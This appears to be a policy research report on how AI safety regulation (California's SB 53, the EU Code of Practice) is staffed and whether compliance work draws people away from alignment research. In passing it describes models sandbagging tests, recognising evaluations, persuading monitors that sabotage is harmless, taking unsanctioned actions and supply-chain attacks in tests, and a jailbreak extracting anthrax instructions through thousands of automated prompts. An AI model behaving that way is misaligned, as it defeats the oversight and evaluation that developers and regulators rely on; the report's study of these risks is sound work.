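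Anthropic describes much of this as "an evolution of practices we've followed for years". It has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023 and was already publishing system cards with its new models. If so, the compliance department's work under SB 53 was mostly writing. Somebody had to match existing practices to the statute's clauses, fill any gaps and word the result so that the company could keep its promises. A lawyer can do most of that, with researchers checking the technical passages.

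Anthropic did not quantify "much," and it had a reason to stress continuity. It had endorsed the bill and was using the announcement to argue for a similar federal law, which is easier to sell if compliance is cheap. The claim is still believable because the earlier policy and system cards are public and cover similar topics. It is less informative about other developers. A company that had never run such tests would need evaluators to build them before it could truthfully describe them.

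Anthropic now has a framework for complying with SB 53 and other regulation, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary and can go beyond the law or differ from it. Having both is convenient for the company, which can probably promise more in the voluntary policy than California can enforce. It also creates a small amount of permanent work, since someone has to keep the two documents and the reports based on them consistent. Anthropic gives part of that job to its research operations staff.

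SB 53 may take up researchers' time mainly in later years, because a duty that took no extra research time when the law began could take some later, even if the law doesn't change. Anthropic supports the law partly because it stops developers from quietly dropping their commitments. Suppose its evaluators decide in 2028 that one of the promised tests has become useless. Without SB 53, they could stop running it that week. Under the law, they must either keep running it or help the lawyers write a public justification for the change.

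### Surveys of ordinary companies

One company's advertisements can't show what is normal. The best survey evidence comes from the IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and, more recently, AI governance (the rules and checks an organisation applies to its use of AI). *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) uses a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 respondents in 45 countries and territories. Privacy departments had the main responsibility for AI governance in 22% of organisations, and legal and compliance departments in another 22%. IT had it in 17%, data governance in 10%, ethics and compliance in 6% and security in 5%.

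Half of these organisations had put AI governance in a privacy, legal, compliance or ethics department. Where privacy was in charge, 67% of respondents were somewhat or totally confident that their organisation could comply with the EU AI Act. The figure was 74% where ethics and compliance was in charge, 36% where IT was, and 52% overall. Fuelle and Sentinella conclude that privacy and ethics departments are better candidates than IT to lead AI governance.

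I don't put much weight on that conclusion. A lawyer may be confident because she knows the law well, or because she doesn't know enough about the system to worry. Organisations that leave AI governance to IT are also less likely to use AI at all, which could explain why their staff are less sure about the rules. Even in this sample, 49% of respondents named a lack of understanding of AI and its underlying technologies as a challenge. Fewer named a shortage of qualified AI professionals, although the report gives that figure as 23.5% in the summary and 31% in a chart.

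The bigger difficulty is that most of these organisations do different work from a frontier developer. Randstad, a recruitment company that contributed a case study, runs AI governance from its joint legal and data protection department. The EU treats AI systems that select job candidates as high-risk, so Randstad has to consider whether its tools treat applicants fairly and lawfully. Employment lawyers and privacy specialists know a lot about that, but much less about whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen, which Randstad has no reason to assess.

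The survey dates from spring 2024, before the Code of Practice existed or SB 53 became law, so it also can't show how companies staffed compliance with either. It may also overstate the importance of privacy departments. The IAPP sought respondents for a later survey, *Organizational Digital Governance Report* (2025), among its own members, and if it did the same in 2024, many respondents would have worked in privacy. The 2024 survey therefore supports the claim that ordinary companies can govern their use of AI mostly with compliance staff and lawyers, but it is only weak evidence that frontier developers can.

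The case study closest to a frontier developer is Cohere, a startup that builds AI models for businesses. It has one Responsible Machine Learning team, in which technical experts develop methods for making models safe and secure, lawyers and policy specialists connect these methods to what regulators expect, and compliance professionals build the resulting controls into products. Anthropic's compliance officer and alignment researchers are in separate departments, but in a team like Cohere's they would be colleagues. Compliance could then take less time, since a lawyer can settle a technical point in five minutes by asking a colleague. Researchers could also become easier to interrupt, and the time they lose might go unrecorded.

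Pay in the wider industry differs from pay at Anthropic. Kanthasamy and Jones (2025), in *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, surveyed more than 1,600 people in over 60 countries in March and April 2025. In the technology sector, the median salary was $205,000 for people in legal and compliance roles and $221,000, only 8% more, for those in technical AI governance roles. The gap would probably be bigger if most of the technical group could get a job on Anthropic's alignment team. Most technical governance staff in ordinary technology companies probably have more common skills, such as checking data or configuring software, and frontier developers can't count on them to fill evaluation posts.

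### People with both skills

People who follow hiring in AI safety usually class compliance as governance work, alongside legal research and lobbying. They also report strong demand for people who understand both policy and a technical subject such as evaluations or information security. The evidence for that demand is thin, because some of it comes from unpublished data and governance organisations publish very little about whom they need.

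Still, the demand fits what Anthropic asks of its coordinators. The programme manager has to understand an evaluation report, and the research operations specialist has to know terms such as pretraining and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and question a weak explanation. Neither has to write the code for a test. Anthropic calls the required knowledge "conceptual", and a good technical journalist could probably learn it in a few months. Anthropic prefers candidates who are familiar with alignment research but doesn't require it.

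Where people with both skills come from matters a great deal for alignment research. The field loses nothing when a lawyer learns to read evaluation results, but it may lose years of work when an experienced evaluator moves into a policy job. Pay makes that move unattractive at Anthropic, at least into research operations, where the highest salary on offer is $40,000 below the lowest for an alignment researcher. The programme manager's post pays even less.

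Commitment to AI safety can be a motive as well as money. Anthropic wants a programme manager who genuinely cares about its safety mission, and the same concern leads many people into alignment research. Organisations that work on AI safety can usually hire lawyers and finance staff from outside the field, but they tend to want programme managers who already know it. Coordinating posts are therefore the compliance jobs most likely to attract people who might otherwise have become researchers.

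Some of those people would not have found a research job anyway, because there are too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers. For example, a physics graduate might finish a short training programme in alignment and find that no team has room for her. If she then spends two years coordinating risk reports, alignment research loses little in the short run, and she learns how evaluators work. But if a team would have hired her the following spring, the field loses a researcher.

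## Who can run the required model evaluations

Anthropic's lawyers and programme managers rely on other people to test its models, and the EU's Code of Practice sets a high standard for those tests. Some of these tests don't require alignment researchers. A biologist and a good software engineer can test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, but testing whether it would deceive its developer is much closer to alignment research.

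### How an evaluation works

To test whether a new model could help a beginner make a dangerous pathogen, a developer first chooses the threat to examine. Samwald and colleagues require signatories to write scenarios for each risk and to design their tests using outside information, such as scientific literature or expert interviews. A biologist should lead this step because she knows which stages of the work beginners fail at. Someone without her training might test for textbook facts, which would reveal little about the danger.

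The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests leading models before release, treats threat modelling as a separate job. It has advertised for researchers to develop threat models from its own test results and from the literature on cybersecurity and machine learning. Companies often overlooked threat modelling before the Code, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), so it is new work for some of them.

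The biologist then writes tasks and a marking scheme, and an engineer builds the software that gives the model the tasks. Cyber tests take more work to build. One AISI test is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled hacker about 20 hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Only people who know how companies defend their networks can make such a test realistic.

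Appendix 3 of the Code requires evaluations to be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. A test is internally valid if the score reflects what the model did rather than a flaw in the method, such as answers that were already in the training data. It is externally valid if the result also holds outside the test. It is reproducible if another team gets the same result using the same method. Engineers can deal with most of this, but they need the biologist to judge whether success on the tasks would mean success in a laboratory.

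A low score means little until someone has tried hard to get a higher one. The Code requires evaluators to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could, under conditions like those in which customers will use it. This work, called elicitation, is mostly engineering. Evaluators might give the model more time to reason, better tools or some extra training. Testing a model's safeguards, which the Code also requires, takes many of the same skills. In one such test, a chatbot refused direct requests from four AISI experts to explain how to make weaponised anthrax, but they got it to do so by using a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts. The leader of AISI's red team is a computer scientist.

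Running the test also takes engineers, who have to keep many attempts going, record the outputs and stop the model from getting out of the test environment. An agent took unsanctioned actions during one of the AI Security Institute's own routine cyber tests, and in October 2026 the institute described changes it had made to secure its evaluations.

Someone then has to read the transcripts, because a model can fail for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as a crashed tool or a refusal to answer. The Code requires engineering support to find and fix such problems. An engineer can spot a crash, but may not notice that an answer marked wrong would have worked.

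An engineer who knows some statistics can do the statistical analysis, which is fairly simple but easy to get wrong. If a model fails a task *n* times in a row, the highest success rate consistent with those failures at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), assuming the attempts are independent. After 20 failures, the model could still have a success rate as high as 14%, and it takes about 300 failures to lower that limit to 1%. AISI has released a free tool called optstop that stops a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

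Interpreting the results is harder. The Code requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm, and the estimate can be anything from a label such as "moderate" to a percentage range and a range of damage in euros. According to AI Frontiers, companies had typically just compared test results with a threshold. No formula converts a score of 60% into a probability of harm, so the biologist and an experienced evaluator have to work it out together. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, adds that companies must decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody holds them accountable for those decisions. A compliance officer could make sure someone records the decisions, but she couldn't make them herself.

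### The qualifications in Appendix 3.4

The Code doesn't say that any of these people must be alignment researchers. Appendix 3.4 requires the team as a whole to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk, so no single member needs both. It then lists "indicative" qualifications, any one of which can be enough:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk
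- having designed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field

A penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems, would qualify for cyber tests after three years in the job. She and an experienced machine-learning engineer could form a qualified team even if neither had read an alignment paper. In new fields, equivalent experience also counts, whether from studying the subject or from work with directly transferable knowledge. Loss of control is surely a new field, so a recent graduate might formally qualify to test for it.

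The Code also sets a standard for the tests themselves. Evaluators must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives them, for instance by sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Those techniques come largely from alignment research and change quickly, so a qualified team could still be using outdated methods. The developer therefore probably needs someone who follows alignment research closely, whatever her formal qualifications, though she may only need to advise on the biology and cyber tests rather than run them.

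The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. That has to cover designing or adapting a test, debugging it, running it and analysing the results. Four weeks is reasonable for adapting an existing test but short for inventing one, so a developer planning around it needs people working on its tests long before the model is ready. The lighter checks that developers run during training, many of them automated, don't have to meet the requirements of Appendix 3.

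### Where alignment researchers are hardest to replace

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The table below compares the staff needed for two kinds of test.

| Step | Biological or cyber test | Test for deception or loss of control |
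|---|---|---|
| Choosing the threat | Biologist or security specialist | Alignment researcher |
| Building the tasks | Biologist or security specialist, with an engineer | Alignment researcher, with an engineer |
| Elicitation | Engineer, with advice on sandbagging | Engineer and alignment researcher |
| Running the test | Engineer | Engineer |
| Checking transcripts | Engineer and biologist or security specialist | Engineer and alignment researcher |
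| Statistics | Engineer | Engineer |
| Interpretation | Biologist or security specialist, with an experienced evaluator | Alignment researcher |

The two columns differ because a good result can prove more in an ability test than in a test for deception. If a model breaks into a test network, evaluators know it can do so. The main risk in an ability test is underestimating the model, and better elicitation reduces that risk. But a model that behaves honestly in a test for deception may be honest, or it may have noticed that it was being tested, and repeating the test won't tell evaluators which. AISI studies whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour, and someone who doesn't know that research could easily take a reassuring result at face value.

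Compliance evaluations and alignment research also share some methods. The Code's examples of evaluation methods include "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a fault so that they can study it. A team might train a model to hide its abilities and then check whether the team's sandbagging test detects this. An alignment researcher could publish that experiment as a paper.

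Other tests require both security and alignment expertise. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with software or services that the victim relies on. Building a convincing simulation takes a security specialist. The test measures whether the model will attack without authorisation, and explaining the result is a job for alignment researchers.

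Deception matters in every test, since a model could hide its knowledge of biology too, so alignment researchers have some part in assessing all four risks. That part can be small. Once a researcher has developed a good check for sandbagging, engineers can apply it to many tests and call her when a result looks odd. She would have to do more if new models kept defeating the check.

Tests for manipulation mostly need social scientists. AISI has a human influence team, and in 2025 AISI published a study that found chatbots can change people's political opinions. In July 2025, AI Frontiers noted that Anthropic's framework didn't address manipulation and that Meta's left out loss of control. To cover all four risks, Anthropic would have needed social scientists, and Meta, which didn't sign the Code, would have needed people who understand alignment.

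### Do the same people do both?

The AI Security Institute is a useful comparison because it both runs evaluations and does alignment research. Its job board has separate headings for chemistry and biology, cyber and autonomous systems, human influence, red-teaming and alignment, which suggests that the work divides by specialism. But the opening under alignment was for someone to lead work on "risk modelling and mitigations" for AI agents. The Code requires risk modelling, so the same person could do alignment research and work that a company would count as compliance.

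Anthropic doesn't fully separate compliance work from alignment research, since its alignment team assesses new models before release. Comparing the contributor lists of 2026 system cards with the bylines of alignment papers would show how many people do both, but not how much time each spends on compliance.

The overlap is easier to miss among engineers. AISI's opening in chemistry and biology was for a senior software engineer, and its opening in human influence was for an engineering lead. Anthropic's alignment team also wants strong engineers, and an engineer who can build reliable software for testing a model's biology can probably build it for alignment experiments too. So a biology testing team may still hire someone an alignment team would have liked to hire. There are many more such engineers than alignment researchers, though, and plenty of them would otherwise be building products.

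### Independent evaluators

The Code also requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test the model, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. These evaluators must meet a stricter standard than a company's own team. They must have significant expertise in the risk and also be skilled and experienced in testing models. A biologist who had never tested a model could join the company's team, but she would need experienced colleagues to work as an outside evaluator.

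Total demand depends on how many companies the rules cover. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs said they had assumed only 5 to 15. If ten companies each released two models a year that needed full assessment for four risks, they would need 80 sets of external tests a year. That is a lot for a young field, even if one evaluator can cover several risks. The chairs also warned that hundreds of models might pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years unless the Commission updated it.

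A company that can't find a qualified evaluator may go ahead without one if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must also allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because of this exemption, a shortage of evaluators leads to less outside testing, which limits how many researchers the requirement can draw away from alignment but also weakens the evidence about the model. A company that would rather avoid outside scrutiny has little reason to search hard, although the AI Office could object to a half-hearted search.

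Companies can get some outside testing from people with no connection to alignment. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Once specialists have built such a benchmark, many evaluators may be able to use it. The Code encourages companies to share test methods and infrastructure for much the same reason.

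Outside evaluators also have a role after release, and this part of the Code may even help alignment research. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, again unless it counts as similarly safe or safer. The access includes the model's written reasoning, if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company can't normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. A university researcher who studies deception would otherwise struggle to get this access, and she could use it for research she already wanted to do.

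### Recruitment by governments

Governments need evaluators too. The EU's AI Office can now run its own evaluations, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The staffing figures below come from Stan, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* and the AI Security Institute. The target of 100 comes from the Code's chairs.

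| Organisation | Staff | Target or plan |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, safety unit | 36 in July 2026 | 100 |
| EU AI Office, safety and compliance units together | 71 in summer 2026 | At least 200, proposed by the MEP Axel Voss; about 40 new posts expected in 2027 |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250 in August 2025, of whom about 90 were technical; more than 100 technical staff since | No headcount target; £66 million a year |

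Other counts put the EU's safety unit at about 40 people. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites one such count from September. The New York Times' figure of roughly 100 employees at AISI probably leaves out most non-technical staff.

Even with all 40 new posts filled, the EU's two units would have 111 people, just over half of what Voss wanted. In November 2025, the AI Office planned to hire 53 more people (MLex, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*), and it was adding 38 when enforcement began (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). A Pour Demain report recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

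The Office's difficulty in hiring technical staff goes beyond pay. In autumn 2025, Transformer found that the Office's advertised salaries ran from $55,000 to $120,000, with very low taxes, while technical staff at top AI companies could easily earn more than a million dollars. Recruits must also be EU citizens, and hiring takes months, so some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applications for the Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the European Commission announced in August 2026 that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist.

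Most people in the EU AI Office's safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe. Many of its specialists therefore come from a field that overlaps little with alignment. The unit has also hired people from organisations closer to AI research. Jan Brauner, its first staff member, came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the UK's AISI. At least two people moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025, so the EU and UK are partly competing for the same staff.

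AISI has been better at recruiting from AI companies. The Code's chairs said it had hired leading experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by using its own headhunters, who travelled to California, and by paying far more than government usually does. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), which is still little more than half the lowest salary Anthropic advertises for an alignment researcher. The New York Times reports that many AISI staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages.

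The people who move don't necessarily leave alignment research. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI, which studies alignment and funds outside research, and is its chief scientist. Some of the others weren't alignment researchers before they moved. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before joining AISI, which made her its vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

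However, governments pay less, so their technical recruits are mostly people who care a lot about AI safety and might otherwise have chosen alignment research. Alignment research may therefore lose more when a government hires an evaluator than when a company attracts an equally skilled one with money. The UK government plans to invest another £120 million in AISI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, so AISI may soon recruit more such people.

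The US government's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is much smaller. The New York Times put its 2026 funding at about $10 million. At $200,000 per employee, this would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing. The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials. The centre is therefore unlikely to take many researchers from alignment, though it could if Congress gave it a budget like AISI's.

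Demand for evaluators could rise faster in Europe. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier developers. Five evaluators at each of ten companies would make 50, more than the AI Office's whole safety unit has now.

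## Who can write and check the case that a model is safe enough

After evaluators test a model, someone has to use their results to make the case that it is safe enough to release. A good programme manager can write most of this case but needs help with a few parts, and whether the conclusion is right often depends on those parts.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI admits that it will be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power.

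Suppose a developer wants its own staff to use a new model as a coding agent. The developer claims that the agent won't get sabotaged code into its systems. It argues that a second AI model monitors the agent's work, no code runs while an alarm is open, and the developer takes the agent offline after the first genuine alarm. As evidence, it shows that the monitor caught 97 of 100 pieces of sabotaged code that engineers had planted.

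How much protection the monitor's 97% catch rate gives depends on what the company does after an alarm. If the company stops the agent at the first alarm, an agent attempting sabotage has a 3% chance of getting anything through. But if busy engineers delete the bad code and let the agent continue, its chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%, assuming the attempts are independent. A numerate programme manager can do this calculation and can also read the alarm records to find out what the engineers actually do, which an alignment researcher might never think to check.

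She is less likely to ask whether the monitor would still catch 97% if a capable model had written the sabotage. Engineers wrote the planted code, and a model might write something subtler, or add a comment that persuades the monitor the change is harmless. Someone who has studied how models get past monitors would test this by having a model write the sabotage and try to mislead the monitor. If the monitor then caught only 60%, the claim would fail, even though every sentence in the original case was true.

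| Part of the case | What a skilled generalist can do | What takes research skill |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | State it precisely and say which models and uses it covers | Notice a danger that it leaves out |
| Argument | Set out the steps and find gaps or contradictions | Judge whether each step would hold against a model that was trying to defeat it |
| Evidence | Collect the results and check them against the records | Know how a dangerous model could produce the same results |
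| Conditions for failure | Watch for them after release | Work out what they are |

### What Measure 7.2 asks for

The last row of the table matters in Europe because Measure 7.2 of the Code of Practice requires a developer to give, in its Model Report, a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, including the safety margins it has allowed. The developer must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how it decided to go ahead, which whoever took the minutes can write.

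The conditions for failure are harder to list. A policy writer can supply some obvious ones, such as theft of the model weights. But in the coding example, the most important condition is that a model learns to persuade the monitor, and only someone who knows that models can do this will list it.

The list of limitations in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August under the company's own policy, would answer this part of Measure 7.2 quite well. Anthropic concedes that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The models may also recognize tests more often than it thinks, and some kinds of misalignment may appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects. All four limitations come from research on how tests of AI models go wrong. A compliance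 officer could copy the list into next year's report, and it might still be accurate, but she wouldn't know when to add a fifth item.

Once the list exists, she becomes more useful. She can do things that researchers are often bad at, such as assigning each condition to a named engineer, asking every month whether anything has changed, and making sure that a change triggers the new assessment the Code requires.

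The same report shows how much judgement goes into the argument. The third of the eight main claims in its section on misalignment is that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment of them. Its wording for these supporting claims is more cautious, describing them as showing that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

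Someone has to decide whether four moderately reassuring arguments add up to a very reassuring one. Suppose each argument would look just as good for one misaligned model in three. If the four fail independently, one misaligned model in 81 would pass all of them. But if all four share a weakness, such as being unable to detect a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, one in three could still pass. An editor can make the argument read smoothly in either case, but to choose between the two figures, she would need to know how the four kinds of evidence could fail together.

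### Karnofsky's background

Anthropic has already let a non-researcher lead much of this work. Holden Karnofsky has a degree in social studies, worked at a hedge fund and co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities. He was later chief executive of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the main funder of nonprofit work on AI (Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). In 2023 he worked on the first proposals for responsible scaling policies with METR, a nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of frontier models. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the drafting of the third version of its policy, released in February 2026.

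Karnofsky wrote the main report in Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) with three co-authors, including the alignment researchers Samuel Bowman and Fabien Roger. Two more alignment researchers, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, reviewed it internally. The report covered the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the outside reviewers redacted and unredacted drafts.

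Karnofsky's example therefore shows only that someone with no research training can lead the writing of a safety framework and help write a risk report at a company where alignment researchers do much of the writing and checking. He had also spent many years thinking about AI risk and paying people to study it. A compliance officer from a medical device company won't be able to do that work for some time, if ever.

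### Karnofsky's account of the work

In February 2026, Karnofsky published a personal account of the Responsible Scaling Policy's effects inside Anthropic. He wrote that safety-minded people often do much of the work such policies create. If a policy requires a huge effort for a modest gain in safety, it could divert those people from what should be their top priorities.

This is direct testimony about crowding out from somebody who was there, but it is easy to read too much into it. Karnofsky describes diversion as a risk and gives no count of people or hours. "Safety-minded" staff also include security engineers and managers, who wouldn't otherwise be doing alignment research. And he was defending a looser policy that he had pushed for over about a year, which gave him a reason to dwell on the costs of a strict one. (He is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, as Gyges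 notes.)

His examples are more informative. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model posed little risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. The policy required the company to make its models robust against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer dangerous requests. Researchers prioritized building filters against jailbreaks largely because of the policy.

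Besides building the filters, staff had to put them into the live product, keep their running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and decide who should get an exemption. Business partners that sold access to the models had to run the same filters. Many of the people needed for this work had other priorities. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have become so resistant to these jailbreaks without something like the policy, but he is quite unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

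The policy also led the security staff to concentrate on preventing the theft of model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems. Karnofsky worries that they neglected duller precautions that would have protected against more kinds of attack. If he's right, a badly chosen requirement can waste the time of scarce security specialists even if it diverts no alignment researchers from their work.

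However, he thought that writing the 2025 report on the new safeguards was helpful. The writers had to gather information from across the company, which gave them a much better idea of where the biggest weaknesses were and which parts of their argument mattered most. The report was also useful afterwards, because when somebody proposed changing a filter or exempting a customer, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

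So some of the hours a company's researchers spend on such a report also count as safety work, because that work makes the model safer or helps an alignment team decide what to study next. If Anthropic had given the whole job to a lawyer, it would still have got its document, but the people responsible for the safeguards might have learnt much less about the safeguards' weaknesses.

All of this concerns a voluntary policy, which Anthropic has rewritten. The new version drops the implied promise to pause development unilaterally if the company can't keep the risks low. It also relies on risk reports, which describe the level of risk but don't have to prove that the company has met a fixed standard. Karnofsky thinks this makes honesty easier, since the old policy put enormous pressure on staff to conclude that a model was below the next danger threshold.

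A company can't rewrite a law when the work becomes too heavy, so a badly designed law could divert safety staff for longer than a badly designed company policy. But the state laws require much less than Anthropic's old policy did, so his testimony is better evidence of who does the work than of how much work the laws will create.

### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI began to build a similar system in autumn 2026. In September, it published early guidelines for safety cases, which it described as an "aspirational north star". The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

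In November OpenAI described three stages in a model's life: research, use by the company's own staff, and release to customers. *Managing frontier AI risk* explains the safeguards at each stage and the reviews a model must go through before moving to the next.

A developer that works this way needs safety arguments at several points in a model's life. The earliest are the hardest to write because training is still changing the model. Europe's rules concentrate the work around release, so OpenAI's system could take more of its researchers' time than the law does.

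Some of OpenAI's claims are easy to check. For example, the company says it can stop the output of models in its research systems within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news report (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). An engineer can test that by timing a shutdown. Whether 35 seconds is fast enough is much harder to judge, because it depends on what the model could do in that time and whether anybody would notice the trouble early enough to give the order.

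### Checking the procedure and checking the argument

A reviewer can check whether a company followed its procedures without knowing whether its safety argument is any good.

| Did the company follow the procedure? | Is the argument sound? |
|---|---|
| Did it run every test that its framework promises? | Would those tests have caught a dangerous model? |
| Do the figures in the report match the records? | Do the figures support the conclusion? |
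| Did an engineer look at every alarm? | Could a model persuade the monitor not to raise one? |

Procedural checks can still be valuable. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI may have broken California's AI safety law with its latest releases because it hadn't published risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). This kind of check doesn't require any knowledge of machine learning. Someone compares the company's framework with what it has published online, and a lawyer decides whether any omission breaks the law.

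The best recent example for the right-hand column is METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examines the section with the eight claims. The reviewers describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and used only the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and METR didn't change any conclusions in response to the company's comments.

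METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic that, as of 15 July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. The Japanese article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes these findings in detail. The reviewers found Anthropic's reasons for its conclusion weak, and the main reason they did accept may not hold for long, because models keep getting more capable.

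Some of METR's criticisms required considerable specialist knowledge. Anthropic had used a benchmark of covert capabilities to estimate whether its models could evade the company's internal monitoring. The reviewers considered the benchmark a poor substitute for testing the monitoring itself, because it missed tactics such as convincing the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Models had since used such tactics in real incidents. A programme manager could have checked that Anthropic reported the benchmark score correctly, but that would not have fixed this problem.

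The reviewers also pointed out that some later incidents fitted a category of misalignment that Anthropic had argued was unlikely. They thought this cast doubt on the whole argument for expecting few such cases. A well-informed generalist could have known about the incidents, but would have needed to understand the category to see that they counted against the argument.

Access mattered as well as skill. The unredacted report contained examples of worrying behaviour by models and of how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR's reviewers concluded that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and that two of the ways models might sabotage safety research were riskier. Even an excellent researcher with only the public version would probably have underestimated the risk. METR asked Anthropic to publish four of the redacted details. It mainly recommended that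 Anthropic attack its own monitoring system end to end to find weaknesses, and add to its list of dangers the possibility that AI undermines the company's internal decisions about safety.

An earlier review shows that alignment research isn't the only useful background for this work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a February report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. It added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

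Anyone who carefully checked the raw answers could have found the miscounted response, and a social scientist who designs surveys could have made most of the other objections. But METR also noticed that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up AI research before it could fully automate that research. Someone who knows how the research works would see this more easily. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original report alone.

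Anthropic gave METR more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, sharing a private version of its August report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but this time thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A regulator enforcing such a threshold would need someone able to make the same judgement.

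Not everyone who can make such criticisms is an experienced alignment researcher. Nikola Jurkovic, the first author of the October review, joined METR straight from an undergraduate degree. People at METR have argued that few of its staff had full-time jobs in technical AI safety before they joined. Their critics reply that about half of the staff had been in the AI safety community for years and would probably be working on something related if METR didn't exist. Both could be right, in which case METR has hired few people who were already working in alignment, but quite a few who might otherwise have gone into it.

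### Who could audit a developer in Illinois

Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028. The auditors must have experience hiring safety experts but don't have to be experts themselves, so an accounting or consulting firm could sign the audit and bring in specialists for the technical questions.

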